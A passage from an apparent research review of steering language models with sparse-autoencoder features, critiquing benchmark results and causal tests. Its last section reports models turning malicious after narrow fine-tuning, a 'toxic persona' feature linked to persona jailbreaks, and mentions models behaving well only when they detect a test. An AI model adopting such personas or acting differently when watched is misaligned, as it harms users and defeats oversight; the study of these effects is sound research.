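| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Δ Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The improvements over the output score in this table are 41%, 37% and 13%, an average of about 30%. Wang and colleagues report 52.52% in both the preprint and the ICLR 2026 version. They may have averaged the gains of individual SAEs, which would give more weight to SAEs with low starting scores.

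The selection procedure probably inflates the gain. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues formed several groups of features with large changes, some with only one to five features. They measured how well each group steered and kept the best one. Choosing the best group this way would produce some gain even if ΔC didn't predict how well features steer. As in Arad and colleagues' test, dropping a feature also drops the concept it represents.

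Wang and colleagues conclude that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes among the selected features. But their correlation (τ = −0.069) is between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection, not the steering score itself. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.1 to 0.2 and a more interpretable SAE's score from 0.2 to 0.4. Both gains are 100%, so interpretability is unrelated to the gain, but the more interpretable SAE still scores twice as high. To support their conclusion, they would need to correlate interpretability with the steering scores after selection.

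### Adding the neighbours of top-ranked features

AxBench steers with one feature at a time, while other methods combine the features that rank highest in a contrast. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026) tests whether combining the top-ranked features is the best choice. It covers three tasks: resolving conflicts between the prompt and what the model has learned, changing the sentiment of a text, and making text less toxic. It ranks features by mean difference, difference in firing frequency, a combination of the two, or mutual information.

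Adding more features raised the success rate at first, but it then levelled off or fell. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with features chosen at random from roughly ranks 50 to 150. Some of the 32 random selections did better than the original top 100. This alone is weak evidence against the ranking, because success rates are noisy and the best of 32 selections likely benefited from luck.

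The proposed explanation is feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features. An SAE might have separate features for insults, swearing and expressions of anger. If the contrast texts contain many insults but little swearing, the swearing feature will rank low, even though its direction may be just as useful for steering.

The remedy, called NIFS, works as follows:

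1. Take a pool of top-ranked features that is larger than the number k needed.
2. Start with the highest-ranked feature and add it to the core set.
3. Add its nearest neighbours from the pool, judged by the cosine between feature directions.
4. Go on to the next feature in the ranking until there are k features in total.
5. Multiply the coefficient of each neighbour by its highest cosine with any core feature, so that less similar neighbours count for less.

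The table shows success rates in percent for features ranked by mean difference, next to a dense vector made from the same kind of contrast:

| Model and task | Unsteered | Dense vector | Top SAE features | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, knowledge conflicts | 38.1 | 63.6 | 68.5 | 68.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 59.7 | 62.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, toxicity | 62.8 | 67.9 | 80.8 | 85.3 |
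| Gemma 2 2B, knowledge conflicts | 41.1 | 60.3 | 58.5 | 59.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 46.9 | 47.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, toxicity | 62.5 | 70.8 | 73.8 | 73.8 |

Neighbours raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking method, by between 0.02 and 4.5 percentage points. This consistency is more convincing than any single result, because most of the gains are small and the paper's significance threshold, p < 0.1, is lenient.

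A control on the toxicity task with Gemma 2 2B shows that the neighbours matter. With the mean-difference ranking, adding the neighbours of the core features to the original top features raised the score from 68.6% to 70.2%, while adding random features from the pool lowered it to 67.0%. However, the baselines here are up to six points lower than those in the main results for the same model and task. Another table, which tests the weighting in step 5, has the same heading but repeats the baselines for Llama 2 on knowledge conflicts, so it is probably mislabelled.

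Neighbouring features can't make up for a bad contrast. In Gemma 2 2B, the top-ranked feature for toxicity is labelled as relating to creativity in arts and design, and the third-ranked feature as relating to medical test results. Their neighbours include features for emoticons and punctuation. The fourth-ranked feature, for expressions of anger, has more plausible neighbours, which relate to profanity and strong negative emotions.

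### SAE features and dense vectors

SAE features beat the dense vector in five of six cases in the NIFS results, but lost to it in AxBench. The main difference is that AxBench used a single SAE feature. When a behaviour is spread over many features, a dense vector will include it, but one feature can capture only part of it. A vector built from many SAE features resembles a dense vector filtered to keep the parts that differ most clearly between the two groups of texts.

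The higher success rates with SAE features may come with less fluent text. On the sentiment task, Llama 2's fluency score was 3.98 with the top SAE features and 4.37 with the dense vector. Stronger steering could explain both the higher success rate and the lower fluency, so a fair comparison would plot success against fluency for both methods over a range of steering strengths.

An SAE can also help build a better dense vector. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use one to reduce the influence of accidental differences between the two groups of texts. They score each SAE feature by the difference between its group means divided by the sum of its group variances, and select the top k. They multiply the activations of these features by a factor m, leave the others unchanged, decode the result and add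 back the reconstruction error. They then compute a mean difference or train a linear probe on the modified vectors.

For the mean difference, we can work out what this does. Let aᵢ be the activation of feature i on a text and dᵢ its decoder direction. Each residual-stream vector x becomes

x′ = x + (m − 1) Σ aᵢdᵢ

where the sum covers the top k features. If v is the original dense vector and Δᵢ is the mean difference of feature i, the new vector is

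v′ = v + (m − 1) Σ Δᵢdᵢ

The method adds a vector of selected SAE features to the dense vector, so it doesn't remove any noise. The larger m is, the less the dense vector matters. Zhao and colleagues tried values of m from 10 to 100, at which the SAE part probably dominates.

They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with 50 prompts per concept. The success rate is the increase in the share of outputs with the desired behaviour:

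| Concept | Mean difference | With SAE | Linear probe | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (flattery) | 18% | 24% | 10% | 22% |
| Corrigibility | 28% | 30% | 6% | 20% |
| Preference for immediate reward | 12% | 18% | 14% | 18% |
| Amazon reviews | 38% | 44% | 18% | 22% |
| Political speech | 20% | 36% | 12% | 22% |
| Twitter sentiment | −2% | 2% | −2% | 8% |

All twelve results improved, and ratings of the outputs' relevance to the topic stayed similar overall. But each of the 50 prompts counts for two percentage points, so the gain for corrigibility with the mean difference is a single extra success. The SAE method also involves choosing among 35 combinations of k and m, in addition to the steering strength. If Zhao and colleagues chose the best combination on the same 50 prompts, this could account for several of the smaller gains.

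They also amplified features outside the top k to check whether these were noise. Steering usually got worse, but in some cases it worked about as well as before. In those cases, the features may have contained part of the concept, as feature splitting would predict.

### Control and explanation

Prompting is a better choice than steering for getting Gemma to write about hair. It had the highest overall score in AxBench, and neither Arad and colleagues nor Jørgensen and Hansen found SAE features that matched it. Where prompting isn't suitable, a set of SAE features can be competitive with a dense vector, and the choice between them should depend on tests of the particular behaviour.

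These comparisons measure how well features steer the model, and a feature that steers poorly can still help explain a behaviour. Steering with the "primary" feature does not make the model write "primary", but the feature may be part of why the model writes "school" after that word. One could test this by switching the feature off in texts that contain "primary" and checking whether "school" becomes less likely. Conversely, the "hair" feature steers well but may be inactive when the unsteered model writes about hair.

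## How can one show that a feature causes the behaviour it is named for?

If a model flatters users more after a researcher adds the direction of a "flattery" feature, this shows that the added vector can cause flattery. The model still may not use this feature when it flatters without steering, and "flattery" may not be the right name for it.

Two effects need separate measurements. Write R for the rate at which the behaviour occurs:

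sufficiency effect = R(feature raised) − R(unsteered), on prompts that rarely produce the behaviour

necessity effect = R(unsteered) − R(feature switched off), on prompts that often produce it

Most steering studies measure only the sufficiency effect. A feature can have a large sufficiency effect and no necessity effect if the model normally flatters by other means. The reverse is also possible. Switching off a feature for grammatical English might end the flattery, but only because the model could no longer write coherent text.

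Ronge and colleagues adopt a similarly structured definition from Freiesleben. A part of a model represents addition, for example, if it becomes active whenever the model adds and removing it leaves the model unable to add. Feature labels usually come from activations alone, so evidence for the second condition has to come from interventions.

### Four rivals to the causal claim

A successful steering experiment has several possible explanations besides the one in the label. This table uses the "flattery" feature as its example:

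| Rival explanation | What might be happening | A test |
|---|---|---|
| General disruption | Any push of this size makes the model less critical | Add random directions of the same size |
| Promotion of related words | The direction makes "brilliant" and "wonderful" more likely | Measure flattery without words, for example by the mark the model gives a bad essay |
| A broader or different concept | The feature stands for enthusiasm | Check whether the model also praises things the user had no part in |
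| A shared downstream cause | Many directions set off one later feature for agreeing, which the "flattery" feature rarely does in ordinary text | Hold the later feature at its unsteered value while steering, and switch the "flattery" feature off in ordinary text |

Word promotion is easy to miss. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) notes that the usual ways of selecting features and validating them by steering don't generally separate abstract features from ones tied to particular tokens. Inserting words into the input, as Ma and colleagues did for reasoning features, tests what makes a feature fire. Testing how the feature affects the output requires a measure of the behaviour that the promoted words can't affect.

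### One feature at five strengths

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that the usual check, which steers with a single feature at one coefficient, fills in only one cell of a larger table they call the steering grid. The rows are what the researcher steers with (a single feature, several features together, or a random direction), and the columns are steering coefficients.

Reading along a row can reveal a broader or different concept. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with Qwen's "AI self-disclaimer" feature, 26221, on questions such as "Are you sentient?" and counted the disclaimers. They ran a similar test with feature 3997 in Gemma 2 2B, whose label also mentions disclaimers. The coefficients are ±500 and ±1000 for Qwen, and ±200 and ±400 for Gemma:

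| Share of answers | Strongly suppressed | Suppressed | Unsteered | Amplified | Strongly amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Qwen: intact text | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Gemma: disclaimer | 2.8% | 61.1% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 55.6% |
| Gemma: written as "we" | 100% | 100% | 5.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma: intact text | 0% | 88.9% | – | 44.4% | 0% |

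If a feature causes disclaimers, suppressing it should reduce them and amplifying it should not. In Qwen, suppressing and amplifying the feature both reduced disclaimers. At a steering strength of 500, the model instead wrote like a contemplative philosopher, and its use of introspective vocabulary rose from 0.62 to 15.2 words per 100. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes only the direction's effect at ordinary strengths.

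The amplified Qwen text was mostly damaged, so part of the fall in disclaimers may be due to general disruption. Steering with random directions of the same size would show how large that part is, but the study doesn't report their effect on disclaimers. On eight other introspective questions, the pattern was the same but weaker. Disclaimers appeared in 23% of unsteered answers, 8% at −500 and 2% at 500.

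Gemma is the cleaner case because its text stayed intact at −200. All the answers switched to "we", as in "We could say we'd go with the concept of 'generative AI'", but 61.1% of them still contained a disclaimer. As the label predicts, Gemma's disclaimers fell steadily under suppression and stayed level under moderate amplification. The label doesn't mention the change from "I" to "we", which is good evidence that it is incomplete. However, Gemma doesn't show Qwen's fall in disclaimers under both suppression and amplification, except where the text breaks down.

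### Labels from steered text

If a label based on activating texts can miss what a direction does, one remedy is to base the label on the feature's effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to do this. One gives a language model the tokens at the top and bottom of the feature's logit-lens list. The other amplifies the feature on 32 random passages and uses the tokens whose logits change most.

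To test the labels, the researchers steered a model with the labelled feature and with two random features, and generated 12 short texts with each. A judge model saw one label and the three sets of texts, and had to pick the set that matched. The researchers adjusted the steering strengths so that all three features changed the next-token probabilities by the same amount, so the judge couldn't just pick the strangest set. For SAE features in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, the judge was right 49.2% of the time with labels from activating texts and about 55% of the time with labels from promoted tokens, compared with 33% for guessing. The labels from activating texts were better at predicting when a feature fires, and combining both sources worked best.

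Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output label named a more general concept, and for another 23, the two labels described different but compatible aspects. For example, one feature fires on texts about business and competition but promotes words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation.

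A good output label doesn't establish what the feature does in ordinary text. A label made from the tokens a feature promotes should match steered text that is full of those tokens, even if the feature only promotes words.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen relabelled feature 26221 using text generated while steering with it. They gave two Claude models twelve answers generated at a steering coefficient of 500, without saying where the answers came from. Both models replied "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic". The phrase "any topic" probably reflects the choice of prompts, which included recipes and car repair. The unsteered answers used for comparison all came from introspective questions.

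The labels for the unsteered answers may be more informative. Two other Claude models described these answers as introspective reflection on personal thoughts and growth, and neither mentioned disclaimers. If the feature had been given that label from the start, we would have expected amplification to increase contemplative language. The original label seems to have summarised the activating texts poorly, and blind labelling before any steering would have helped.

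### A rule written in advance

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also looked for more features that switch to a different kind of coherent text. They fixed a rule before generating the data. A feature counts as a switch if, at some strength:

- its typical words are at least 30 percentage points less frequent than at their peak
- fewer than 10% of texts are degenerate
- the average negative log-probability of the text under the unsteered model is less than twice its unsteered value

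They applied the rule to 50 Qwen features and 12,000 texts. It flagged only feature 21165, whose output was single words separated by commas. It did not flag feature 26221, the main Qwen example. That feature's typical words became more frequent, appearing in 97.9% of texts, and its text was far too unexpected under the unsteered model, at 6.8 times the usual value.

The researchers argue that the third condition is at fault, because a coherent change of voice is inherently surprising and repetition is not. This criticism is reasonable, but the Qwen example still failed its planned test, which makes it an exploratory finding. As printed, the rule would also flag a correctly labelled feature when suppressing it works as intended, because the typical words would become rarer in otherwise normal text.

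A second search, designed after the fact, took the outputs that passed a stricter repetition check and ranked them by how much their vocabulary had changed. Model judges then rejected all of the top ten as degenerate. Feature 26221 ranked second, so unless the researchers left it out, the judges rejected the main example too.

The study therefore does not estimate how often labels are incomplete. It covers three models with at most 8 billion parameters each, a few features and one kind of behaviour. For two of the models, the SAE was trained on the base model, before it was tuned as a chat assistant.

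### Three features at once

Qwen has features for philosophy of mind, self-disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed any one of them at −500, the model could still write recipes and tyre instructions. When they suppressed all three together at −500, it kept the recipe layout but filled it with invented names and codes, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+". A detector for such placeholders flagged 7 of 72 texts.

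Any push of the same size, or any three features, could have had this effect, so the researchers tested both possibilities. To test the first, they drew 50 random directions and used a coefficient that changed the residual stream's length and angle by about as much as the three features did. To test the second, they formed five sets of three other features that are active on practical tasks but unrelated to the philosophical vocabulary. Each set's combined direction had nearly the same length as the original.

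| What was suppressed | Placeholder text | Flagged as degenerate | Diversity relative to unsteered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three features | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| The philosophy feature alone, at twice the coefficient | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Five sets of three other features | 0 of 360 | 8.3% to 54.2% | 0.30 to 1.17 |

The controls support only the conclusion that these three features cause an unusual kind of damage, not that they cause more damage overall than the controls do. The random directions triggered the degeneration detector twice as often as these three features, and so did even the mildest of the five other sets.

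Even the narrow conclusion rests on few texts. Four of the seven placeholders came from the recipe prompt, where the other sets produced none in 60 texts. If all 72 recipes had been equally likely to contain a placeholder, the chance of all four falling among the original set's 12 recipes would be about 1 in 2,000, but this is a single prompt. The detector's patterns evidently came from the three-feature outputs, so it might miss other kinds of nonsense. Three of the six texts it flagged from random directions were false alarms that contained only ordinary brackets, such as "fiscal year (FY)".

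Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features are jointly necessary for filling a text with sensible content, but their experiment doesn't test this. Their ranking selected these features for being more active in philosophical answers than in recipes, so suppressing them in a recipe mostly pushes the model in the opposite direction. Testing necessity would require setting the three activations to zero, which would change almost nothing if the features are nearly inactive in recipes.

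Other comparisons in the study show why the interventions being compared should change the residual stream by similar amounts. Amplifying the three features together at 500 put philosophical nouns into 88.9% of the practical texts, while amplifying the philosophy feature alone at 500 put them into none. Amplifying that feature alone at 1000, which changes the residual stream by about as much as the three together at 500, put philosophical nouns into 55.6% of the texts, so the difference at 500 can't all be attributed to combining the features.

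In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing three features at a coefficient of −10 made 20.8% of practical texts degenerate, compared with 0% when one feature was suppressed at the same coefficient. When the single feature was suppressed more strongly, to match the length of the three features' combined vector, 12.5% of texts were degenerate and diversity fell as much as it had with all three. Most of the apparent joint effect may therefore come from stronger steering.

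### Random directions as a control

Steering with a random direction can raise or lower a model's scores, so a comparison with the unsteered model alone isn't enough to show that an effect is specific to the feature. In Qwen, the matched random directions reduced the text's lexical diversity by about a third, although most of the recipes still mentioned tomatoes or olive oil. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports modest gains from random directions on three tasks, including MMLU and a jailbreak benchmark. With another steering method, random directions lowered the average accuracy over 11 tasks.

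How much damage random directions do also varies between models. In Gemma, amplifying three features made 58.3% of practical texts degenerate, compared with 1.7% for random directions of matched size. With suppression, the figures were 2.8% for features and 5.0% for random directions. In Llama, random directions left diversity at 0.90 of its usual value, while suppressing features at matched size cut it to about 0.3. In Qwen, both feature and random directions did damage, and only the kind of damage differed. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen summarise the results for all three models as feature directions damaging unrelated tasks where random ones don't, but that describes only Llama and amplification in Gemma.

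The feature should be compared with random directions on the behaviour named in its label. Suppose a "flattery" direction raises flattery by 30 points, and none of 50 random directions of the same size does as well. If the feature were just another random direction, it would have had a 1 in 51 chance of ranking first. This rules out size as the explanation, but the direction may still only be promoting flattering words, or may represent a broader concept than flattery.

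Sets of other features are a stricter control than random directions. A random direction is nearly at right angles to almost everything the model represents, so it may have only a weak effect on later layers, whereas other features' decoder directions come from patterns in real activations. A good control feature is active on the same kind of text, is steered with a vector of the same length, and has a label unrelated to the behaviour. Matching the effect on the next-token probabilities is useful when directions of equal length differ greatly in how much they change the output, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues matched their controls this way.

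### An effect through an unused path

Even a specific effect that no control reproduces may come from a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this for activation patching, which copies part of the model's activity on one text into its run on another. One of their examples is a toy network with three hidden units:

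h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

For an input x, the output is x, all of which comes from the third unit. The first unit carries x but does not affect the output. The second unit would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero.

Suppose we run the network on x = 0 and copy in the activity for x = 1, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. This adds (½, ½, 0), the part of (1, 0, 1) that lies along that direction. The output rises by 2 × ½ = 1, as if the input had changed. Yet the third unit stays at zero, and the whole effect goes through the second unit, which is never active in the normal network. Setting the second unit to zero during a normal run would reveal this, because the output wouldn't change.

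A similar effect appeared in a language model that had to choose the right name from two to complete a sentence. Copying one direction of a feed-forward layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but copying the layer's entire activity, which includes that direction, increased it by 8%. Other researchers have replied that such effects can still be meaningful.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how one part can have a larger effect than the whole. Let Δ be the difference between the model's states on two texts, and let w hold the output's sensitivity to each coordinate. For small changes, copying the whole difference changes the output by w·Δ. Copying only the part along a unit direction d changes it by

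(w·d)(d·Δ)

For a complete set of directions at right angles to each other, these effects add up to w·Δ. With Δ = (1, 1) and w = (2, −1), copying the first coordinate gives 2, copying the second gives −1 and copying both gives 1. The first coordinate alone has twice the effect of both together because the second cancels half of its effect. A larger effect therefore isn't a sign of a purer feature.

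Tanyel and Ayvaz also trained directions in six small models to have a strong effect on the output. The trained directions had a reliable effect at 4,300 of the 4,630 combinations of layer and part of the sentence where copying the whole state had none. An effect from steering at some location is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that location.

SAE decoder directions should be less prone to this, because SAE training rewards reconstruction rather than effects on the output. In a published benchmark that Tanyel and Ayvaz re-examined, trained directions beat the whole-state copy in 251 of 261 comparisons. Four methods that didn't use the intervention's effect beat it in 92 of 1,044. But a researcher who tries hundreds of features at many strengths and keeps the strongest result is also selecting for large effects.

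The difference in a model's behaviour between two texts is a useful ceiling on the effect a feature should have. Copying all of a layer's activity from one text into the model's run on the other, at every position, gives the same next-token prediction as running the first text. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 5% of otherwise identical harmless ones. The layer's activity then accounts for a difference of 75 points, and a feature that raises refusals by 90 points has an effect that the model doesn't produce by itself.

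### Switching the feature off in ordinary text

Ablation directly tests whether the model ordinarily uses the feature to produce the behaviour. The researcher takes prompts on which the model shows the behaviour on its own and sets the feature's activation to zero. If the feature is already inactive on these prompts, ablation changes nothing, and the feature can't be a cause of the behaviour there.

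Hoang and colleagues compare the SAE's reconstruction without the feature to its full reconstruction. Both leave out the reconstruction error, so it can't explain a difference between them. Ablating other features that are equally active on the same tokens shows whether the result is specific to that feature.

If ablating a feature doesn't change the behaviour, the feature may play no part in it, or similar features may take over when it is gone. Ablating the feature together with its nearest neighbours can distinguish these cases, provided other groups of features of the same size are ablated as controls.

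To test whether a feature is sufficient to cause a behaviour under realistic conditions, a researcher can raise its activation only to values that it reaches naturally. For example, they can record the activation on a text with the behaviour and clamp the feature to that value on a similar text without it. The effects are often small, but a small effect within the natural range is better evidence about the feature's ordinary role than a large effect at ten times its natural maximum.

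### Reading and writing

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tests the two directions of the claim separately. The reading test presents a concept and checks whether the matching feature fires and whether ablating it removes the concept from the output. The writing test leaves the concept out and checks whether forcing the feature on puts it into the output. Both tests use the score

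specificity = change in the target concept's output / mean absolute change in the other concepts' outputs

With a specificity of 1, the target changes no more than everything else.

The main experiments use a small artificial network that compresses 32 known concepts into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs on it and matched each concept to the feature whose decoder direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity with it. Concept 8 matched feature 78 with a cosine of 0.9997. Feature 78 never fired in 500 samples containing concept 8, so its reading specificity was zero, but steering with it gave a writing specificity of 310.

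This happens because concepts 1 and 8 point in almost exactly opposite directions. The network can store both on one axis because they rarely occur together. The SAE learned a single decoder direction for that axis, and since its encoder can't output negative values, the feature fires only for concept 1. But subtracting the direction produces concept 8. All five such cases, across two SAEs, had a reading specificity of zero and a writing specificity between 143 and 310.

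A feature can therefore steer a concept it never detects. This result depends on ignoring the sign. If the sign is counted, feature 78 is a feature for concept 1, and the SAE has no feature for concept 8. In all of Bal's clear cases, the feature steers a concept without detecting it. The "primary" feature that Arad and colleagues studied looks like the reverse, since it fires on its word but doesn't make the model write it.

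In the audit, 17 of the 22 matched features (77%) in a poorly trained SAE never fired for their concept. The abstract reports this as "up to 77%" of the features that passed a cosine threshold of 0.90, but the paper identifies only one of the 17 as having passed it. When Bal retrained the SAEs with fixed computing settings, the count was 3 of 18 for the poor SAE and 2 of 22 for the good one.

Bal also applied the method to a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight prompts for and eight against each. Only seven concepts had a matching feature above a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those seven features never fired. The 95% Wilson interval for 1 in 7 is 3% to 51%, so the sample is too small for a precise estimate of how common the problem is. Bal also checked only the last token of each prompt, so the feature may have fired earlier.

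### A protocol for one feature

An invented example shows how these tests could fit together. A researcher uses a contrast to find feature 512, and the texts that activate it most strongly suggest the label "asking for clarification". The model replies with a question to 70% of ambiguous requests, such as "Book the usual table", and to 5% of clear ones. The researcher has 100 requests of each kind from a new source and generates one answer to each.

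1. Write down the claim. Switching the feature off should reduce clarifying questions by at least 10 points on ambiguous requests, and raising it should add at least 10 on clear ones. Decision: fix the prompts, the scoring and these thresholds. Anything changed later counts as exploratory.

2. Check when the feature fires. At the last prompt token, it is active on 88 ambiguous requests and nine clear ones. It is also active on 12 of 100 clear requests phrased as questions, so it doesn't just detect question marks. Its activation is typically 6 and rarely exceeds 14. Decision: continue.

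3. Switch it off on the ambiguous requests. Clarifying questions fall from 70 to 41, because the model stops asking on 33 requests and starts on four. The 95% interval for the reduction is about 19 to 39 points. Switching off any of ten other features that are equally active on these requests changes the count by at most three. Decision: the feature contributes to the behaviour in ordinary text, but it isn't the only cause, since the model still asks 41 times.

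4. Raise it on the clear requests. Clarifying questions rise from 5% to 14% at an activation of 6, and to 31% at 14. At 60 they reach 90%, which is more than even ambiguous requests produce, and the text becomes repetitive. Decision: use the result at 14 and ignore the one at 60.

5. Compare with controls of the same length. Fifty random directions give rates between 3% and 8%, and 20 unrelated features that are often active on requests give 2% to 12%. Decision: reject general disruption.

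6. Test for word promotion. The direction favours "which", "could" and "clarify". Raising the logits of these words by the same amount, without steering, gives only 9%. In another test, the model chooses between two arbitrary codes, one for answering and one for requesting details, and raising the feature increases requests for details from 6% to 24%. Decision: promoting these words doesn't explain the effect.

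7. Look for a broader concept. In small talk, where nothing needs clarifying, raising the feature increases replies with a question for the user from 20% to 52%, and switching it off lowers them to 9%. Four of five blind labellers describe the steered replies as "asks the user questions". Decision: drop the original label, adopt theirs and test it on new prompts.

8. Trace the effect. Feature 9040 in a later layer is active whenever the model asks a question. Holding it at its unsteered value cuts the effect in step 4 from 26 points to 5. Switching off feature 512 on the ambiguous requests lowers 9040's activation by a third. Decision: 9040 is part of the route by which 512 normally acts. If it hadn't responded to switching off 512, the steering would probably have used a route that other features normally drive.

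9. Test the new label on 100 fresh small-talk prompts. Raising the feature increases replies with a question from 18 to 49, and switching it off lowers them to 8. Decision: report that feature 512 contributes to asking the user questions, including clarifying ones, in this model, and give both effects with their intervals.

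## How well do claims about personas, deception and test awareness hold up?

Researchers have used steering to investigate why some models turn malicious after narrow training, what changes inside a model when it plays a character, whether a model's denials of consciousness are sincere, and whether models behave well only because they recognise a test. These studies chose their features in different ways and ran different controls, so some conclusions are much better supported than others.

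### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow task. In the first known case, Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same result after fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

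To find features behind the change, they compared two versions of a model instead of two groups of prompts:

1. Run GPT-4o and a fine-tuned version on the same 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.
2. Encode the middle layer with an SAE of 2.1 million features, and average each feature's activation over all tokens outside the system message.
3. Rank the features by how much their average rose, using nine misaligned models, and keep the top 1,000.
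4. Steer the original GPT-4o with each candidate at a coefficient of 0.4, where 1 is the typical size of the activations. Keep the 40 that cause the most misalignment.
5. For each of these, try coefficients up to 0.75 and use the highest that leaves at most 10% of answers incoherent. Keep the ten strongest features.
6. Work out what the ten features represent.

Both versions answer the same questions, so differences between prompts can't explain the ranking. But fine-tuning on car advice may also increase the activation of features for cars or for a certain style of answer. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) adapts the method to cancel out shifts that come only from fine-tuning on a subject.

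A strength of the OpenAI study is that it used steering to choose its ten features before anyone interpreted them, so appealing labels couldn't influence the choice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* took the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most for each subject, then selected from these by hand using their descriptions, giving priority to those of jailbreaks, uncensored personas and mocking tones. A list made this way will contain persona features even if misalignment has some other cause, so it can't independently confirm the OpenAI result.

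The strongest of the ten is feature 10, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced them. It is numbered 10 because nine features rose more during fine-tuning, but none of those nine was among the ten best for steering.

The first sweep used the same coefficient for all 1,000 candidates, so steering strength alone doesn't explain why some features stood out. Their scores are probably somewhat too high, because the same 44 questions were used to rank and select the features and to measure their main effect. Steering with random directions would show how much misalignment any steering of this strength causes.

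Two further results don't depend on the 44 questions. When the researchers ranked features using only the fine-tuning examples, feature 10 still came 58th out of 2.1 million. Steering the original model with feature 10 also made it better at predicting every bad-advice dataset and worse at predicting almost all the good-advice ones. Training on bad advice can therefore reduce its loss directly by raising this feature, which is a plausible reason why the feature rises.

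### Toxic persona or toxic text?

Feature 10 activates most strongly on quotes from morally questionable characters and, in chat data, on jailbreaks. The logit lens gives tokens such as "killing" and "executions", and the steered model writes like a comically evil character. This evidence would also fit a feature for toxic or violent content, regardless of who is speaking.

To test whether the feature represents a persona, Wang and colleagues used 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions. The feature's highest activation separated jailbreaks that assign a persona from ordinary instructions with an AUC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93. However, the judge that sorted the jailbreaks looked for transgressive personas. Such prompts often describe the character's contempt for morality at length, so they may contain more toxic language than a jailbreak disguised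 as historical research. A crossed design could separate the effects of persona and toxic language by adding toxic texts without a persona, such as a news report on a massacre, and prompts with kind personas.

Better evidence for personas comes from outside the SAE. When the researchers rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for bad answers, its written reasoning mentioned other characters more often, including a "bad boy persona". The model and training method differ from those in the SAE experiments, but this evidence doesn't depend on a feature label.

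The title's claim that persona features "control" emergent misalignment is too strong if it means that feature 10 accounts for most of the misalignment. Steering GPT-4o with feature 10 made it recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, and no single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour. Some models fine-tuned on human-written data also gave misaligned answers with little activity in feature 10, although many of those answers were barely coherent.

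Feature 10 can also be more active than it was originally in models that show little or no misalignment. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. In another test, fine-tuning a misaligned model on correct health advice lowered its misalignment to 0.5%, but feature 10 stayed above its original level. The feature is therefore a useful warning sign, but its activity alone doesn't determine what the model does. To estimate how much it contributes to misalignment, researchers would have to set it to zero in the misaligned models instead of subtracting its direction.

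### Do characters keep part of the Assistant?

A chat model normally answers as "the Assistant", the helpful character it learned in training. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) examines what happens to this character when the model plays another one. It compares three settings in Gemma 3 4B: ordinary Assistant replies, roleplay as one of four personas, and stories with characters. The personas were Jamy (a janitor in a CD shop), Jane (an English teacher), an assembly robot and a dog called Poppy. The 42,500 samples contained 25 emotions because the researchers expected emotional conversations to bring out differences between speakers.

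They recorded features at three layers, both at the tokens between the user's turn and the reply and at the words "you" and "I". They removed features that fired rarely or about equally in every setting. They also reworded the instructions, for example from "You are" to "Respond as", and dropped features at the turn boundary that no longer fired. This left 108, 225 and 196 features at the three layers, out of about 12,000 to 31,000.

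The paper gives the first threshold in these filters as 40% of the dataset's samples. Assistant samples make up 18% and stories 12%, so this threshold would keep only features active in roleplay. But the paper reports many features found only in stories, so the researchers presumably applied the threshold within each setting.

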